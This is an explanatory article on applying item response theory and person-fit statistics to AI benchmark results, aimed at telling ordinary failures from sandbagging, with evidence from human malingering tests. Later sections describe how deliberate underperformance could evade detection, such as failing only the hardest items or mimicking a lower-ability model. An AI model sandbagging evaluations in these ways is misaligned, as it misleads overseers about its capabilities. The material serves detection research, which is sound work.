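# Using item difficulty to tell ordinary AI failures from systematic ones

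## Benign failure and how item response theory models difficulty

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that use a test-taker's ability and a question's properties, chiefly its difficulty, to predict whether the test-taker will pass the question. Psychologists and educational testers developed the theory from the 1950s onwards, and large admission tests such as the GRE and the GMAT use it. More recently, researchers have applied it to language models, the systems that generate text in chatbots and coding agents. Developers and governments judge these systems largely by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. They usually report the result as a single percentage, which does not show which questions the system failed.

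Two language models could each score 70% on a ten-question benchmark by failing different questions. One might fail the three hardest, and the other the three easiest. Limited ability would adequately explain the first model's failures but not the second's, because a model that can answer the hardest questions should be able to answer the easiest. The second model's failures would probably have another cause, but the pattern alone doesn't show which one. The answer key might be wrong on those three questions, the model's training might have missed one simple topic, or the model might have failed on purpose.

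A benign failure comes from limited ability or chance, with no aim behind it. To judge whether a set of failures looks benign, an evaluator needs to know how hard each question is and how often a model of a given ability is expected to fail it. Item response theory (IRT) provides a way to estimate both.

### The response matrix and the logistic model

Item response theory starts with a response matrix, a table with one row for each model and one column for each item (a single question or task). Each cell holds a 1 for a pass or a 0 for a failure. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected such a matrix for 192 language models and 5,255 items from eight safety benchmarks, with one answer per model and item. A pass in their data meant giving the response the benchmark rewards, often refusing a harmful request, so "ability" there is closer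 to a disposition than to a skill. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, used matrices of results from 102 models on six public benchmarks of the more usual kind, including tests of school mathematics and general knowledge.

IRT places models and items on one scale. A model's position is its ability, written θ, and an item's position is its difficulty, written b. An item's difficulty equals the ability at which a model has an even chance of passing it. *Item Response Theory for NLP*, a tutorial by Lalor, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), lists fitted difficulties for sentences from film reviews that a system must label as positive or negative. "The stupidest, most insulting movie of 2002's first quarter" has a difficulty of −2.46. "Still, it gets the job done - a sleepy afternoon rental", which the answer key also counts as negative, has a difficulty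 of 1.78.

Items also differ in discrimination, written a, which is how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. The two-parameter logistic model, which the statistician Allan Birnbaum set out in the chapter *Some Latent Trait Models*, combines the three quantities:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Only the gap between ability and difficulty matters, multiplied by the discrimination. For a model with θ = 1 and an item with a = 1.5 and b = −1, the product is 1.5 × 2 = 3, and the formula gives a 95% chance of success. At b = 1 the gap is zero and the chance is 50%. At b = 2 it falls to 18%. Changing the discrimination leaves the midpoint alone and alters everything around it, as the same model's chances show:

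| Discrimination | Easy item (b = −1) | Matched item (b = 1) | Hard item (b = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5 | 73% | 50% | 38% |
| a = 1.5 | 95% | 50% | 18% |
| a = 3 | 99.8% | 50% | 5% |

As the discrimination parameter *a* grows without limit, the curve becomes a step, where a test-taker is certain to fail if their ability is below the item's difficulty and certain to succeed if it is above. Sijtsma and Junker (2006), in *Item Response Theory*, a historical review, trace this extreme case to work in the 1930s and 1940s on the rule that anyone who can answer a harder question should also answer the easier ones on the same topic. Real answers don't always follow this rule, so modern IRT predicts probabilities.

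Two variants of the formula are also common. The one-parameter or Rasch model gives every item the same discrimination, so items differ only in difficulty. The three-parameter model adds a floor for lucky guesses, about 25% on a question with four options. This floor affects how to interpret success on hard items. In the example above, it would raise the chance of success at b = 2 from 18% to 39%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose the two-parameter model for their safety benchmarks. Fitted discriminations varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark, which counts against the Rasch model, and a guessing floor improved the fit on only one of the eight benchmarks, by one of the two criteria they used.

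To compare the two models that scored 70% with this formula, suppose the ten items have difficulties evenly spaced from −2.25 to 2.25, all with a = 1.5. A model with θ = 1 would produce the first pattern, seven easy passes and three hard failures, about 13% of the time. Most of the remaining probability goes to patterns that depart slightly from the difficulty order, such as one easier item missed and one harder item passed, so small departures are normal. The second pattern is about seven million times less likely than the first. This ratio is the same for every θ, because ability cancels out when both patterns contain the same number of passes and the items discriminate equally.

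The ability estimate does not reveal an unusual pattern of failures either. Birnbaum showed that under the two-parameter model, all the information the answers contain about ability is in the sum of the passes weighted by their items' discriminations. This sum does not include difficulty, so when discriminations are equal, the two AI models receive the same estimate of θ. A post on *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* by Fonseca Rivera's team points out that a model that fails easy items while passing much harder ones is surprising even if its final score is ordinary. Detecting this pattern requires comparing the individual answers with their predicted probabilities.

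### Estimating abilities and difficulties together

Researchers don't know the models' abilities or the items' difficulties in advance, and estimating either seems to require knowing the other. They judge an item to be hard if able models fail it, but they judge which models are able by whether they pass hard items. They therefore estimate both together, by looking for the values that make the whole response matrix most probable. The models whose answers go into this fit are the calibration cohort.

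Sijtsma and Junker describe two main ways to estimate abilities and item properties. Joint estimation solves for all of them at once. It is simple to state, but its item estimates can stay wrong however much data is collected. Marginal estimation, which is more common, assumes that abilities in the cohort follow some distribution, usually a bell curve, and averages over that distribution to estimate the items. It then estimates each model's ability with the item values held fixed. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used this approach. Hofmann and colleagues used a different fitting method but also held the item values fixed when placing a new model on the scale. An auditor can do the same with a suspect model, so that its answers don't affect which questions count as easy.

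Wallmark and Wiberg (2025) explain in *The Bit Scale* that the scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding the same constant to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. By convention, most researchers set the cohort's average ability to 0 and its standard deviation to 1, so a model two standard deviations above the average passes an item with b = 2 half the time. Difficulty in this sense is always relative to a particular group. Lalor and colleagues report rank correlations of only 0.33 to 0.50 between difficulties estimated from people's answers and those estimated from neural networks' answers. A question that looks trivial to a person may be hard for language models in general, and failing it would then be unremarkable.

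How well calibration works depends on the data. *Item Response Theory*, a teaching page from Michigan Technological University, simulates 50 people answering 20 questions, with abilities and difficulties known in advance. The estimated abilities correlated with the true ones at 0.86 and the estimated difficulties at 0.81, which is respectable for such a small test. But everyone passed one of the questions, and a Rasch fit gave it a difficulty of −28 with a standard error above 71,000. When everyone passes a question, there is no way to tell from the data whether it is slightly or extremely easy. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed such items, along with unanswered ones, which left 5,067 items.

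The teaching page also replaces the answers to five of the 20 questions with coin flips. An item-fit check then flags all five and at least three good questions, which shows that bad questions can distort the estimates for good ones.

Small cohorts are a particular problem in testing language models. Human tests often have thousands of test-takers, whereas a benchmark may have thousands of items and fewer than 200 models. To check how stable their estimates were, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the cohort in half, fitted each half separately, and tracked the 25 items that discriminated best in the first half. In the second half, those items kept only 28% of their fitted discrimination on the benchmark AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. Adding priors, which pull extreme estimates back towards typical values, raised these figures to 68% and 76%. Even then, the highest discrimination estimates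 contain considerable error, which carries over into any baseline built on them.

### What the model assumes

The formula makes predictions only under certain assumptions, and a pattern of failures can look improbable simply because one of them is false.

One assumption of item response theory is that all the answers depend on a single ability. A benchmark that mixes algebra with French history would violate this assumption, since a model could be strong in one and weak in the other. Its failures would cluster by subject, regardless of how difficult the questions were.

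Another assumption is local independence: once ability is known, the answer to one item gives no further information about the answer to any other. The ten probabilities in the earlier example could be multiplied together because of this assumption. Sijtsma and Junker give cases where it does not hold, such as several comprehension questions about the same short story, or a test-taker with special knowledge that bears on only some items. One misreading of the story can then cause four or five failures that the formula would treat as independent.

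IRT also assumes that an item's difficulty and discrimination are the same for every test-taker. A question written in Finnish may be easy for models trained on a lot of Finnish and nearly impossible for equally able models that were not, so a single difficulty value b describes neither group correctly. Finally, IRT assumes that more ability never lowers the chance of passing. Sijtsma and Junker find that this usually holds overall in human data, with many small local exceptions. How far language models meet these conditions has to be tested, because fitting an IRT model does not guarantee that they do.

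### Two meanings of "noise"

Evaluators often describe benign failures as "noise", which can mean two different things. It can mean that failures are spread across items as difficulty predicts, with few on easy items and more on hard ones. It can also mean that the same model fails an item on one attempt and passes it on another.

A simple example separates the two senses. Suppose one model always passes the same 70 items out of 100 and always fails the other 30, while a second model has a 70% chance of passing each item, independently on each run. Both average 70%. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the total variance into data variance, which comes from differences between questions, and prediction variance, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. The total is 0.21 for both models, but it is all data variance for the first and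 all prediction variance for the second. Wang's terms do not exactly match the two senses above, because data noise comes from which questions happened to be included in the benchmark. Still, the example shows that the average score alone is not enough to determine how repeatable a model's failures are.

IRT has the same ambiguity. A 50% chance of passing might mean that this particular model would pass on half of its attempts, or that half of all equally able models would pass every time and the other half never would. Holland (1990) discussed these as the "stochastic subject" and random-sampling interpretations. For a related family of statistical models, Coates (2026) argues in *Are attributes in “true” diagnostic classification modelling studies theoretically distinct from those…* that the two interpretations coincide only if one individual's repeated answers behave like single answers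 from many similar individuals, and doubts that this is generally the case. For example, among students who have not mastered a skill, one may guess at random while another applies the same misconception every time.

Researchers usually calibrate on one answer per model and item, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did. These data support the random-sampling reading but cannot by themselves establish the other reading. A failure on a hard item where many similar models also fail can therefore be benign and still recur on every run.

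The obvious remedy is to repeat the question, which is far easier with language models than with people because, as Wang notes, people cannot completely forget their previous thoughts. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected some answers a second time. Models disagreed with their own earlier results on a median of 2.8% of items on one benchmark and 25% on another. The second benchmark used a scoring method that is sensitive to small changes near its pass mark, so some of that instability probably comes from the scoring, though the two benchmarks also differ in other ways.

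### Sandbagging and the need for a baseline

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, describes it as AI systems concealing their capabilities during evaluation. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use the word more loosely, for models that act unusually cautiously when told they are being evaluated, a behavior that raises their scores on tests that reward refusals.

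*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) raises the concern that if models sandbag, rules based on capability evaluations would systematically underestimate what they can do. A wrong answer looks the same whether the model could not do better or chose not to. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) treats telling sandbagging from incompetence as a problem in its own right. It considers methods that use only behaviour particularly valuable, because an outside evaluator may have no access to a model's internals.

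Behaviour is hard to interpret without some idea of what benign failure would look like. IRT provides a difficulty baseline, the pattern of failures to expect if only ability, item properties and chance are at work. For example, the earlier model with θ = 1 is expected to pass 95% of 200 easy items with b = −1 and a = 1.5, and so to fail nine or ten. Without this baseline, an evaluator who read only the failed transcripts would see a capable model repeatedly getting simple questions wrong, and might well suspect a motive. Forty failures, however, would be far more than chance could explain for a model of that ability. Person-fit statistics extend this comparison to a whole pattern of answers.

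## How to test whether failures fit their difficulty

A person-fit statistic is a number that measures how improbable a pattern of answers is for a test-taker of a given ability. One of the most popular is l_z, which the psychologists Drasgow, Levine and Williams published in 1985. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used it in their audits of language models.

### Calculating l_z

The calculation starts with the log-likelihood, l, the logarithm of the probability of the answers that the test-taker gave. Let P be the chance of passing an item at the test-taker's estimated ability, and let X be 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A pass contributes log P and a failure contributes log(1 − P):

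l = Σ [X log P + (1 − X) log(1 − P)]

An unsurprising answer contributes a number close to zero, and a surprising one contributes a large negative number.

On its own, l is hard to interpret. Every extra item lowers it, and so do items close to the test-taker's ability, where neither outcome is very likely. The next step is therefore to subtract the average value of l for genuine test-takers of the same ability on the same items:

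E(l) = Σ [P log P + (1 − P) log(1 − P)]

The last step is to divide by the standard deviation of l, which is the square root of its variance:

Var(l) = Σ P(1 − P) [log(P / (1 − P))]²

l_z = (l − E(l)) / √Var(l)

A value near zero means the pattern is about as probable as such patterns usually are, and a large negative value means it is much less probable.

Suppose that six items all have a discrimination of 1, with difficulties of ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±2.5, and that a test-taker passes three of them. The difficulties are symmetrical around zero, so three passes give an estimated ability of θ = 0. Each answer then contributes the following to l:

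| Difficulty | Chance of passing | Contribution of a pass | Contribution of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.5 | 92% | −0.08 | −2.58 |
| −1.5 | 82% | −0.20 | −1.70 |
| −0.5 | 62% | −0.47 | −0.97 |
| 0.5 | 38% | −0.97 | −0.47 |
| 1.5 | 18% | −1.70 | −0.20 |
| 2.5 | 8% | −2.58 | −0.08 |

The expected value of l is −2.81 and its standard deviation is 1.29. A test-taker who passes only the three easiest items has l = −1.51, so l_z is (−1.51 + 2.81) / 1.29, or about +1.0. Passing only the three hardest gives l = −10.51 and an l_z of about −6.0. A milder departure, failing the easiest item and passing the item of difficulty 0.5 instead, gives l = −4.51 and an l_z of about −1.3.

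With so few items, we can calculate exactly how unusual these patterns are. There are 20 ways to pass three items out of six, and their relative probabilities are again the same at every ability. Among genuine test-takers who pass three, about 53% pass the three easiest, and about one in 15,000 passes the three hardest. About one in eight produces a pattern at least as improbable as the milder departure, so an l_z of −1.3 is no reason for suspicion. *A Two-Step Method Based on lz\*, for Identifying Effortful Respondents* (Chen, Liu and Liu, 2026) uses the conventional cut-off of −1.645. If the statistic follows a normal distribution, about 5% of genuine test-takers should fall below that value.

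Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, writes the numerator of l_z in another form, which makes it clearer which answers matter:

l − E(l) = Σ (X − P) w, where w = log(P / (1 − P))

Under the two-parameter logistic model, the weight w equals a(θ − b), so an item counts more the further its difficulty is from the test-taker's ability and the more sharply it discriminates. An item whose difficulty equals the test-taker's ability has a weight of zero, so at a fixed θ, passing or failing it does not change l_z.

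### Other measures of the same pattern

The simplest alternative is to count Guttman errors, which are pairs of items where the test-taker failed the easier one and passed the harder one. In *Careless responding detection revisited*, Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues (2024) explain that researchers expect people to answer in line with their total score. The count uses only the order of the items by difficulty, so errors in the fitted discriminations cannot affect it. However, it gives a pair of items of nearly equal difficulty the same weight as a pair at opposite ends of the scale.

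An evaluator can also correlate correctness with difficulty across one test-taker's answers. The correlation should be clearly negative, because correct answers should become rarer as items get harder. Goldammer and colleagues describe a similar measure that needs no IRT model, the correlation between one person's answers and the sample's typical answers.

Outfit and infit come from the Rasch tradition. Both use the squared gap between an answer and its expected value, (X − P)². Outfit divides each squared gap by that item's variance, P(1 − P), and averages the results. Infit adds up the squared gaps and divides the total by the sum of the variances. Both have an expected value of about 1, and higher values mean more surprises than the baseline predicts. For the three patterns in the six-item example, the measures compare as follows:

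| Items passed | l_z | Guttman errors | Correlation with difficulty | Outfit | Infit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three easiest | +1.0 | 0 | −0.88 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| −1.5, −0.5 and 0.5 | −1.3 | 3 | −0.29 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Three hardest | −6.0 | 9 | +0.88 | 6.1 | 4.2 |

The measures agree on the order here, but they can disagree on longer tests. *Dichotomous Infit and Outfit Mean-Square Fit Statistics* (Linacre and Wright, 1994) illustrates this with typical patterns on 16 items. A test-taker who fails the easiest item, passes the next eight and fails the rest has an outfit of 3.8 but an infit of 1.0. Another passes the four easiest items, fails the next four, passes the four after that and fails the last four, which the paper labels "special knowledge". This pattern has an unremarkable outfit of 0.9 but a higher infit of 1.3.

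Outfit gives much more weight than infit or l_z to items far from the test-taker's ability. Sinharay notes that all three belong to one family of statistics and differ in their weights. The difference between passing and failing an item that the test-taker has a 95% chance of passing, compared with one at 70%, matters about ten times as much in outfit, 3.5 times as much in l_z, and just over twice as much in infit. Outfit is a good choice for finding isolated failures on trivial questions, although one mislabelled easy question can inflate it. Infit is better suited to finding unexpected patterns of passes and failures among items of middling difficulty. *What do Infit and Outfit, Mean-square and Standardized mean?*, a short guide on the same website as Linacre and Wright's note, lists "alternative curricula" as one cause of high infit and warns that such patterns can be hard to diagnose.

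An evaluator can't tell from any of these numbers which kind of surprise occurred. In Linacre and Wright's table, a careless failure on the easiest item and a lucky guess on the hardest produce the same outfit and infit values. The evaluator has to look at the individual answers to tell them apart.

Patterns can also be too regular. If a test had ten items at each of the six difficulties above, passing exactly the 30 easiest would give an l_z of about +3.2, because genuine test-takers almost always miss a few easy items and pass a few hard ones. Linacre and Wright suggest that a time limit or a gap in the curriculum could cause such a sharp transition. A language model that deliberately failed everything above a chosen difficulty would also produce one. *Using Person Fit Statistics to Detect Outliers in Survey Research* (Felt, Castaneda and colleagues, 2017) applied a version of l_z to a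 health questionnaire and flagged values beyond 2 in either direction. An auditor who looks only for large negative values would miss these overly regular patterns.

### Comparing topics and conditions

A single statistic for the whole test can hide a problem confined to one part of it. Suppose a benchmark includes 40 chemistry questions, and a model of the estimated ability has a 90% chance of passing each one. It should pass about 36, with a standard deviation of 1.9. If it passes only 28, the result is 4.2 standard deviations too low:

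(28 − 36) / √(40 × 0.9 × 0.1) = −4.2

No single failure here is very surprising, since each had a 10% chance. On a 1,000-item benchmark with the same mixture of difficulties as the six-item example, the eight extra failures would lower l_z by only about one. An evaluator can find these failures by summing the residuals (X − P) separately for each topic, source or prompt style.

Sinharay makes a similar point about human tests. General person-fit statistics are appropriate when the evaluator has no particular kind of misfit in mind, but a more specific test may be more powerful when the evaluator does. For example, the evaluator can test whether one ability accounts for the answers to two sets of items. The evaluator should choose the sets before looking at the failures, because searching through enough groupings will turn up some clusters by chance.

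A poor result in one topic often just reflects a lack of knowledge. In *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave 71 language models 1,100 medical questions, 100 on each of 11 topics. They estimated a separate ability for each topic and found that models' strengths varied widely between topics in ways that did not show in their overall scores. Before estimating these abilities, they checked whether the questions on each topic measured a single ability, and kept only 645 of them. Just 31 of the 100 questions on communication skills passed this check, so questions under one topic label do not necessarily fit one difficulty scale.

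Analysis of differential item functioning (DIF) asks whether an item is harder for one group than for another at equal ability. In educational testing the groups might be speakers of two languages. For a language model they can be two conditions, such as the same questions with and without a statement that the model is being evaluated. One common method adds a term for the condition to the logistic formula:

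log(P / (1 − P)) = a(θ − b) + dC

C is 0 in the ordinary condition and 1 in the other, and d measures how much the condition changes the item's difficulty. If models of the same ability pass an item 90% of the time without the statement and 60% of the time with it, d is about −1.8. If d is zero, the item is equally difficult in both conditions.

To compare test-takers at equal ability, the evaluator needs some items that the condition does not affect, usually called anchor items. If the added statement made every question harder by the same amount, an analysis without anchors would attribute the whole change to lower ability and find no DIF. The method also needs answers from several models or repeated runs, because one answer per condition is too little to estimate a probability well. Even a well-measured difference would not establish a motive, since the statement might also have changed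 the format or length of the model's answers.

### Estimating ability from the same answers

The formula for l_z assumes that the evaluator knows the test-taker's true ability. In practice, the evaluator estimates ability from the same answers that l_z is used to check. The estimate shifts towards a value that makes those answers more probable, which removes some of the variation that l_z should measure. The statistic therefore varies less than a standard normal variable, even on long tests. Chen and colleagues explain that an evaluator who applies the usual cut-off will flag too few test-takers, both genuine and aberrant.

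Tom Snijders worked out a correction in 2001, and the corrected statistic is l_z*. Sinharay's simpler derivation keeps the numerator and replaces Var(l) with a smaller variance:

Var(l) − (Σ P′w)² / I

P′ is the rate at which the chance of passing an item rises with ability. I is the Fisher information, Σ P′² / (P(1 − P)), which measures how precisely the items determine ability.

In the six-item example the correction is zero, because the difficulties are symmetrical around the estimated ability and the terms in Σ P′w cancel. The correction matters for test-takers who are strong or weak relative to the test. On the 60-item version, 47 passes give an estimated ability of about 2. The correction then reduces the variance by 28% and changes an l_z of −1.5 to an l_z* of −1.77, which is beyond the conventional cut-off. This is relevant to language models because a highly capable model's ability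 will often be well above the average difficulty of a benchmark.

Sinharay also found that textbooks and software had copied a mistake from Snijders's paper, an unnecessary adjustment to the mean. The adjustment makes little difference on long tests. However, in simulations of 12-item tests with a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%, a common software package using one popular ability estimate flagged 1.6% of genuine test-takers. The simpler formula without the adjustment flagged 1.2%.

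A strange pattern can also distort the ability estimate itself, and neither version of the statistic solves this problem. Mousavi, Tendeiro and Younesi (2016), in *Person fit assessment using the PerFit package in R*, give an example with ten items of varying discrimination and a floor for lucky guesses. Two test-takers both have a true ability of 0 and pass five items. The one who passes the five easiest receives an estimate of 0.26. For the one who passes the five hardest, the likelihood is almost flat near its peak, with no clear maximum between −3 and 3, so there is no usable estimate. Mousavi and colleagues suggest that such distortions may be one reason IRT-based statistics sometimes detect less than simpler ones, such as counts of Guttman errors.

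### Misfitting test-takers in the calibration cohort

The item values are also estimates, and aberrant answers in the calibration cohort can bias them. Braeken and van Laar (2025) measured this bias in *Reducing Calibration Bias for Person Fit Assessment by Mixture Model Expansion* by simulating eight-question surveys in which 10% or 20% of people answered at random. The usual model, fitted to everyone together, underestimated discrimination by about 13% on average. It also biased the thresholds between answer options, which are the survey equivalent of difficulties, by about 7%.

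Lower discrimination makes surprising answers look more ordinary. For the model with θ = 1 and the easy item with a = 1.5 and b = −1, the true chance of failure is 4.7%, but a calibration that underestimates the discrimination by 13% gives a baseline of 6.8%. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier simulation in which l_z* detected 96% of people who were not trying when they made up 10% of the sample, but only 76% when they made up 30%.

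Braeken and van Laar's remedy is to fit a mixture of two groups, one that follows the IRT model and one that answers at random. The fit estimates the size of the random group along with the item values. For each person it then gives the odds of belonging to that group:

posterior odds = prior odds × (probability of the answers if random / probability of the answers if typical)

This removed nearly all the bias in the item values. About 80% of the people the mixture flagged were answering at random, compared with 75% for the traditional method. Braeken and van Laar consider this adequate for research but not for important decisions about individuals. The mixture also requires the evaluator to specify what aberrant answers look like. This is easy for random answering, but a language model that underperforms on purpose may not answer at random.

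Chen and colleagues instead start by using a clustering algorithm to separate people who spent time on the questions from those who rushed. They then estimate the item values from the slower group and calculate l_z*. In their simulations, this helped when the careless group was large and guessed on 50% to 75% of the questions, but made little difference when the group guessed on fewer than a quarter. The clustering also excluded more than half of the people who were making an effort. That may be acceptable with 1,000 students, but it would be a serious loss with fewer than 200 language models.

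For AI evaluations, the most worrying case is probably one where many models in the cohort share the same fault. Suppose 92% of average models would pass an item with a true difficulty of −2.5, but 40% of the models in the cohort always fail it on purpose. The pass rate among average models falls to about 55%, so the calibration rates the item as moderately difficult, and a new model that deliberately fails it looks normal. Leaving the suspect model out of the calibration does not help if related models remain. An auditor could calibrate on models from different developers, or on older models that seem less likely to behave strategically, but would then have to check that the same difficulties apply to the suspect model.

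### Underperformance that fits the baseline

Some deliberate underperformance is impossible to detect from the pattern of answers, however good the calibration. Suppose a model of ability θ answers every item as a model of ability θ − δ would. Its chance of passing an item is then

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − δ − b)))

The amount of concealed ability, δ, appears only in the difference θ − δ. A model with θ = 2 that hides two units of ability therefore has the same chance of producing any given pattern of answers as a model with θ = 0 that hides nothing. No statistic calculated from the answers alone, including l_z*, outfit and grouped residuals, can distinguish such models.

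To underperform in this way, a model would have to judge how hard each question is for other models and adjust its failure rate to match. Cruder methods can be detected from the pattern of failures. Suppose a model with θ = 2 takes the 60-item test and has a 30% chance of deliberately failing each item. It will pass about 33 items, the same number as an honest model with θ = 0.32. But the honest model would pass about 94% of the easiest items, while the underperforming model would pass only 69%. The underperforming model's l_z would average about −4.

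On a short test, a test-taker may be able to hide deliberate failure by failing only the hardest questions. In the six-item example, a strong test-taker who deliberately fails the three hardest items and passes the rest gets an l_z of +1.0, the best fit possible for a score of three out of six. This matters for evaluations of dangerous capabilities, where the hardest questions may determine whether a model exceeds a safety threshold.

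To detect such cases, an evaluator needs information about the model's ability from outside the test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues re-estimate a model's ability from 40 items, compare the result with its past record, and flag the model if the change is larger than the smallest one a test of that length can detect. In their experiments on models instructed to be extremely cautious, this check found most of the uniform changes that l_z missed. Results from ordinary use could serve the same purpose if the tasks were comparable.

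An outside record doesn't help if the model was already underperforming when the evaluator compiled it, and a new model may have no record at all. Comparing results with the record would also flag a real change in ability, for example if the company hosting the model had replaced it with a smaller or compressed version. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues intend their check to find such replacements as well as sandbagging.

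### From misfit to an explanation

A very low l_z is evidence against the difficulty baseline as a whole, which includes both the item values and the assumptions of IRT, but it does not show which part is false. Its p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if every part of the baseline were true, not the probability that the model was sandbagging.

To decide between explanations, an evaluator has to compare how well each one predicts the data. Suppose a capable model fails 12 easy questions. It would almost certainly do so if the answer key were wrong on all 12, or if it were failing them on purpose. The failures therefore don't change the odds between these two explanations, even if l_z is −10. The odds change only with evidence that the explanations predict differently. If the key is wrong, other capable models should give the same "wrong" answers, but there is no reason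 to expect this if one model is failing on purpose. If the cause is a gap in training, the failures should continue when the evaluator removes every sign of a test. If they stop, deliberate failure becomes more likely, although the evaluator would still have to rule out other effects of the changed prompt.

Studies of human test-takers give good reason not to assume a motive behind misfitting answers. Mousavi and colleagues classified 40 of 430 Iranian high-school students' answer patterns on an intelligence test as misfitting. Students with lower intelligence scores tended to fit worse, as did those who scored higher on neuroticism. These correlations don't establish what caused the misfit, but they suggest that it can be related to ordinary differences between people. Felt and colleagues found 18 unusual patterns among 394 patients, although none of the patients' total scores were outliers.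 They treated these patterns as cases for further inspection, since a patient might have severe problems in one area of life and not in others.

Sinharay recommends combining person-fit statistics with other evidence, such as seating charts, video recordings or follow-up interviews, before concluding that someone cheated. An evaluator of language models can check the answer key, read the transcripts, repeat the failed questions and change the test conditions. Many of these checks take less effort than their human equivalents, and an evaluator can often run them on every flagged item.

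## Evidence from human testing: faked incapacity and careless answers

Psychologists have studied deliberate failure for far longer than AI evaluators. People who claim compensation for a head injury or say they are unfit to stand trial may gain from doing badly on a memory or reasoning test. Psychologists call this malingering, which means faking or exaggerating symptoms for an outside reward. Pearson's *Use of the VIP Test in Forensic Assessment*, a chapter of a test manual, cites a 2002 review of more than 30,000 cases. The reviewers estimated that people faked cognitive impairment in 29% of personal injury cases, 19% of criminal cases and 8% of medical cases in general.

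Clinicians find malingering hard to recognise by judgement alone. *Detection of Malingering on Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices* (Isler, 1997) describes an experiment in which ten experienced neuropsychologists judged test results, knowing that half came from fakers. Their accuracy ranged from chance to 20% above chance. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of faking in the answers, and one of the oldest signs is how failures relate to item difficulty.

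### The performance curve

A performance curve shows a person's accuracy on items of increasing difficulty. When people answer genuinely, their accuracy falls as the items get harder. This is also true of people with brain injuries, although their accuracy may start to fall on easier items. People who fake incapacity often fail easy items as well as hard ones. According to Isler, the usual explanation is that they don't consider difficulty when they choose which items to fail. Their curves are therefore flatter than genuine ones, and can even slope upwards.

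Frederick and Foster tested this in 1991 with 100 puzzles about abstract figures, each with two possible answers. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019) explain in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* that even patients with genuine cognitive impairment could solve the easiest puzzles, and healthy people could only guess at the hardest. Fakers did worse than chance on the easy puzzles and moved towards chance as the puzzles got harder.

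A simple calculation shows how such a curve can arise. Suppose that on a two-option test an honest person passes 95% of easy items, 75% of medium ones and 55% of hard ones. A faker of the same ability sometimes chooses the option that they believe is wrong. Their chance of passing those items becomes 5%, 25% and 45%. With equal numbers of easy, medium and hard items, the results are:

| Behaviour | Easy | Medium | Hard | All items |
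|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 95% | 75% | 55% | 75% |
| Fakes on 40% of items | 59% | 55% | 51% | 55% |
| Fakes on 80% of items | 23% | 35% | 47% | 35% |

The heavier faker has the reversed curve that Frederick and Foster found, because people can reliably fail an item only if they know the answer. The lighter faker still scores above chance overall, but their curve is almost flat.

Isler gives the combined results of Frederick and Foster's three studies, which included 228 instructed fakers, 157 controls and 14 patients. The slope of the curve alone identified 26.3% of the fakers and flagged no honest participants. Scoring below chance identified 11.4% of the fakers. But with only 14 patients, the true false-alarm rate among patients could be almost 20% and still have produced no false alarms. Frederick and Foster also tried multiplying the slope by a measure of consistency, which caught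 more kinds of faker but was less reliable at clearing honest people with high scores.

### Rate of decay on Raven's Matrices

Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices is a widely used reasoning test in which people choose the missing piece of a visual pattern. It has 60 items in five sets of 12, labelled A to E, and the sets become progressively harder. In 1986, Gudjonsson and Shackleton summarised the performance curve on this test in a single number, the rate of decay:

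rate of decay = (2A + B) − (D + 2E)

Each letter stands for the number of correct answers in that set. The formula leaves out set C because it is in the middle. For example, someone who scores 11, 9, 9, 7 and 4 has a total of 40 and a rate of decay of 16 (31 − 15). Someone who scores 8 on every set has the same total but a rate of decay of zero.

The expected rate of decay depends on the total score, since a person who passes everything also has a rate of zero. Gudjonsson and Shackleton therefore used different cut-offs for different totals. For totals near 40, honest test-takers averaged 15.5 and the cut-off was 8.

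Twenty-nine soldiers took the test twice, once honestly and once while faking. The other honest tests came from 27 soldiers of "modest intellect" and 25 whom clinicians were evaluating for neuropsychological impairment. Isler reports that the formula had a sensitivity of 82.8% and a false-positive rate of 4.9%, which correspond to catching 24 of the 29 faked tests and wrongly flagging four of the 81 honest ones.

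In a 1999 cross-validation by McKinzey, Podd, Krehbiel and Raven, the formula again distinguished people trying to fake incapacity from controls. But patients are harder to tell from fakers than controls are, so this result doesn't show how often the formula would wrongly flag patients. Evans, Needham and Wilson (2000), in *Performance of individuals with brain injury on the Ravens Matrices*, applied the formula to 81 people with definite acquired brain injury, and it wrongly flagged two of them (2.5%). They still advised caution in interpreting scores below the cut-off. With a sample of this size, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as 9%.

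Isler's own results were much less encouraging. He tested five groups of 30 people: patients seeking compensation, patients not seeking it, healthy controls, untrained fakers, and fakers with graduate training in neuropsychological assessment. The rate of decay flagged 31.7% of the fakers and 11.1% of the honest participants. It flagged 46.7% of the untrained fakers but only 16.7% of the trained ones.

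The healthy controls had the flattest curves, with an average rate of decay of 8.2, compared with 10.1 for the untrained fakers and about 16 for each patient group. The controls averaged 52 out of 60, so they had little room to decline. A capable language model could have a flat curve on an easy benchmark for the same reason. Person-fit statistics such as l_z take ability into account, so they avoid mistaking this kind of flat curve for a sign of faking.

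Isler suggests that his results differed from the earlier ones partly because his patients had higher average IQs and partly because he had warned his fakers that being too obvious could cost them their settlement and bring court penalties. Gudjonsson and Shackleton had asked their soldiers to fake "substantially and convincingly" below their real ability, without mentioning penalties. These instructions probably produced cruder faking.

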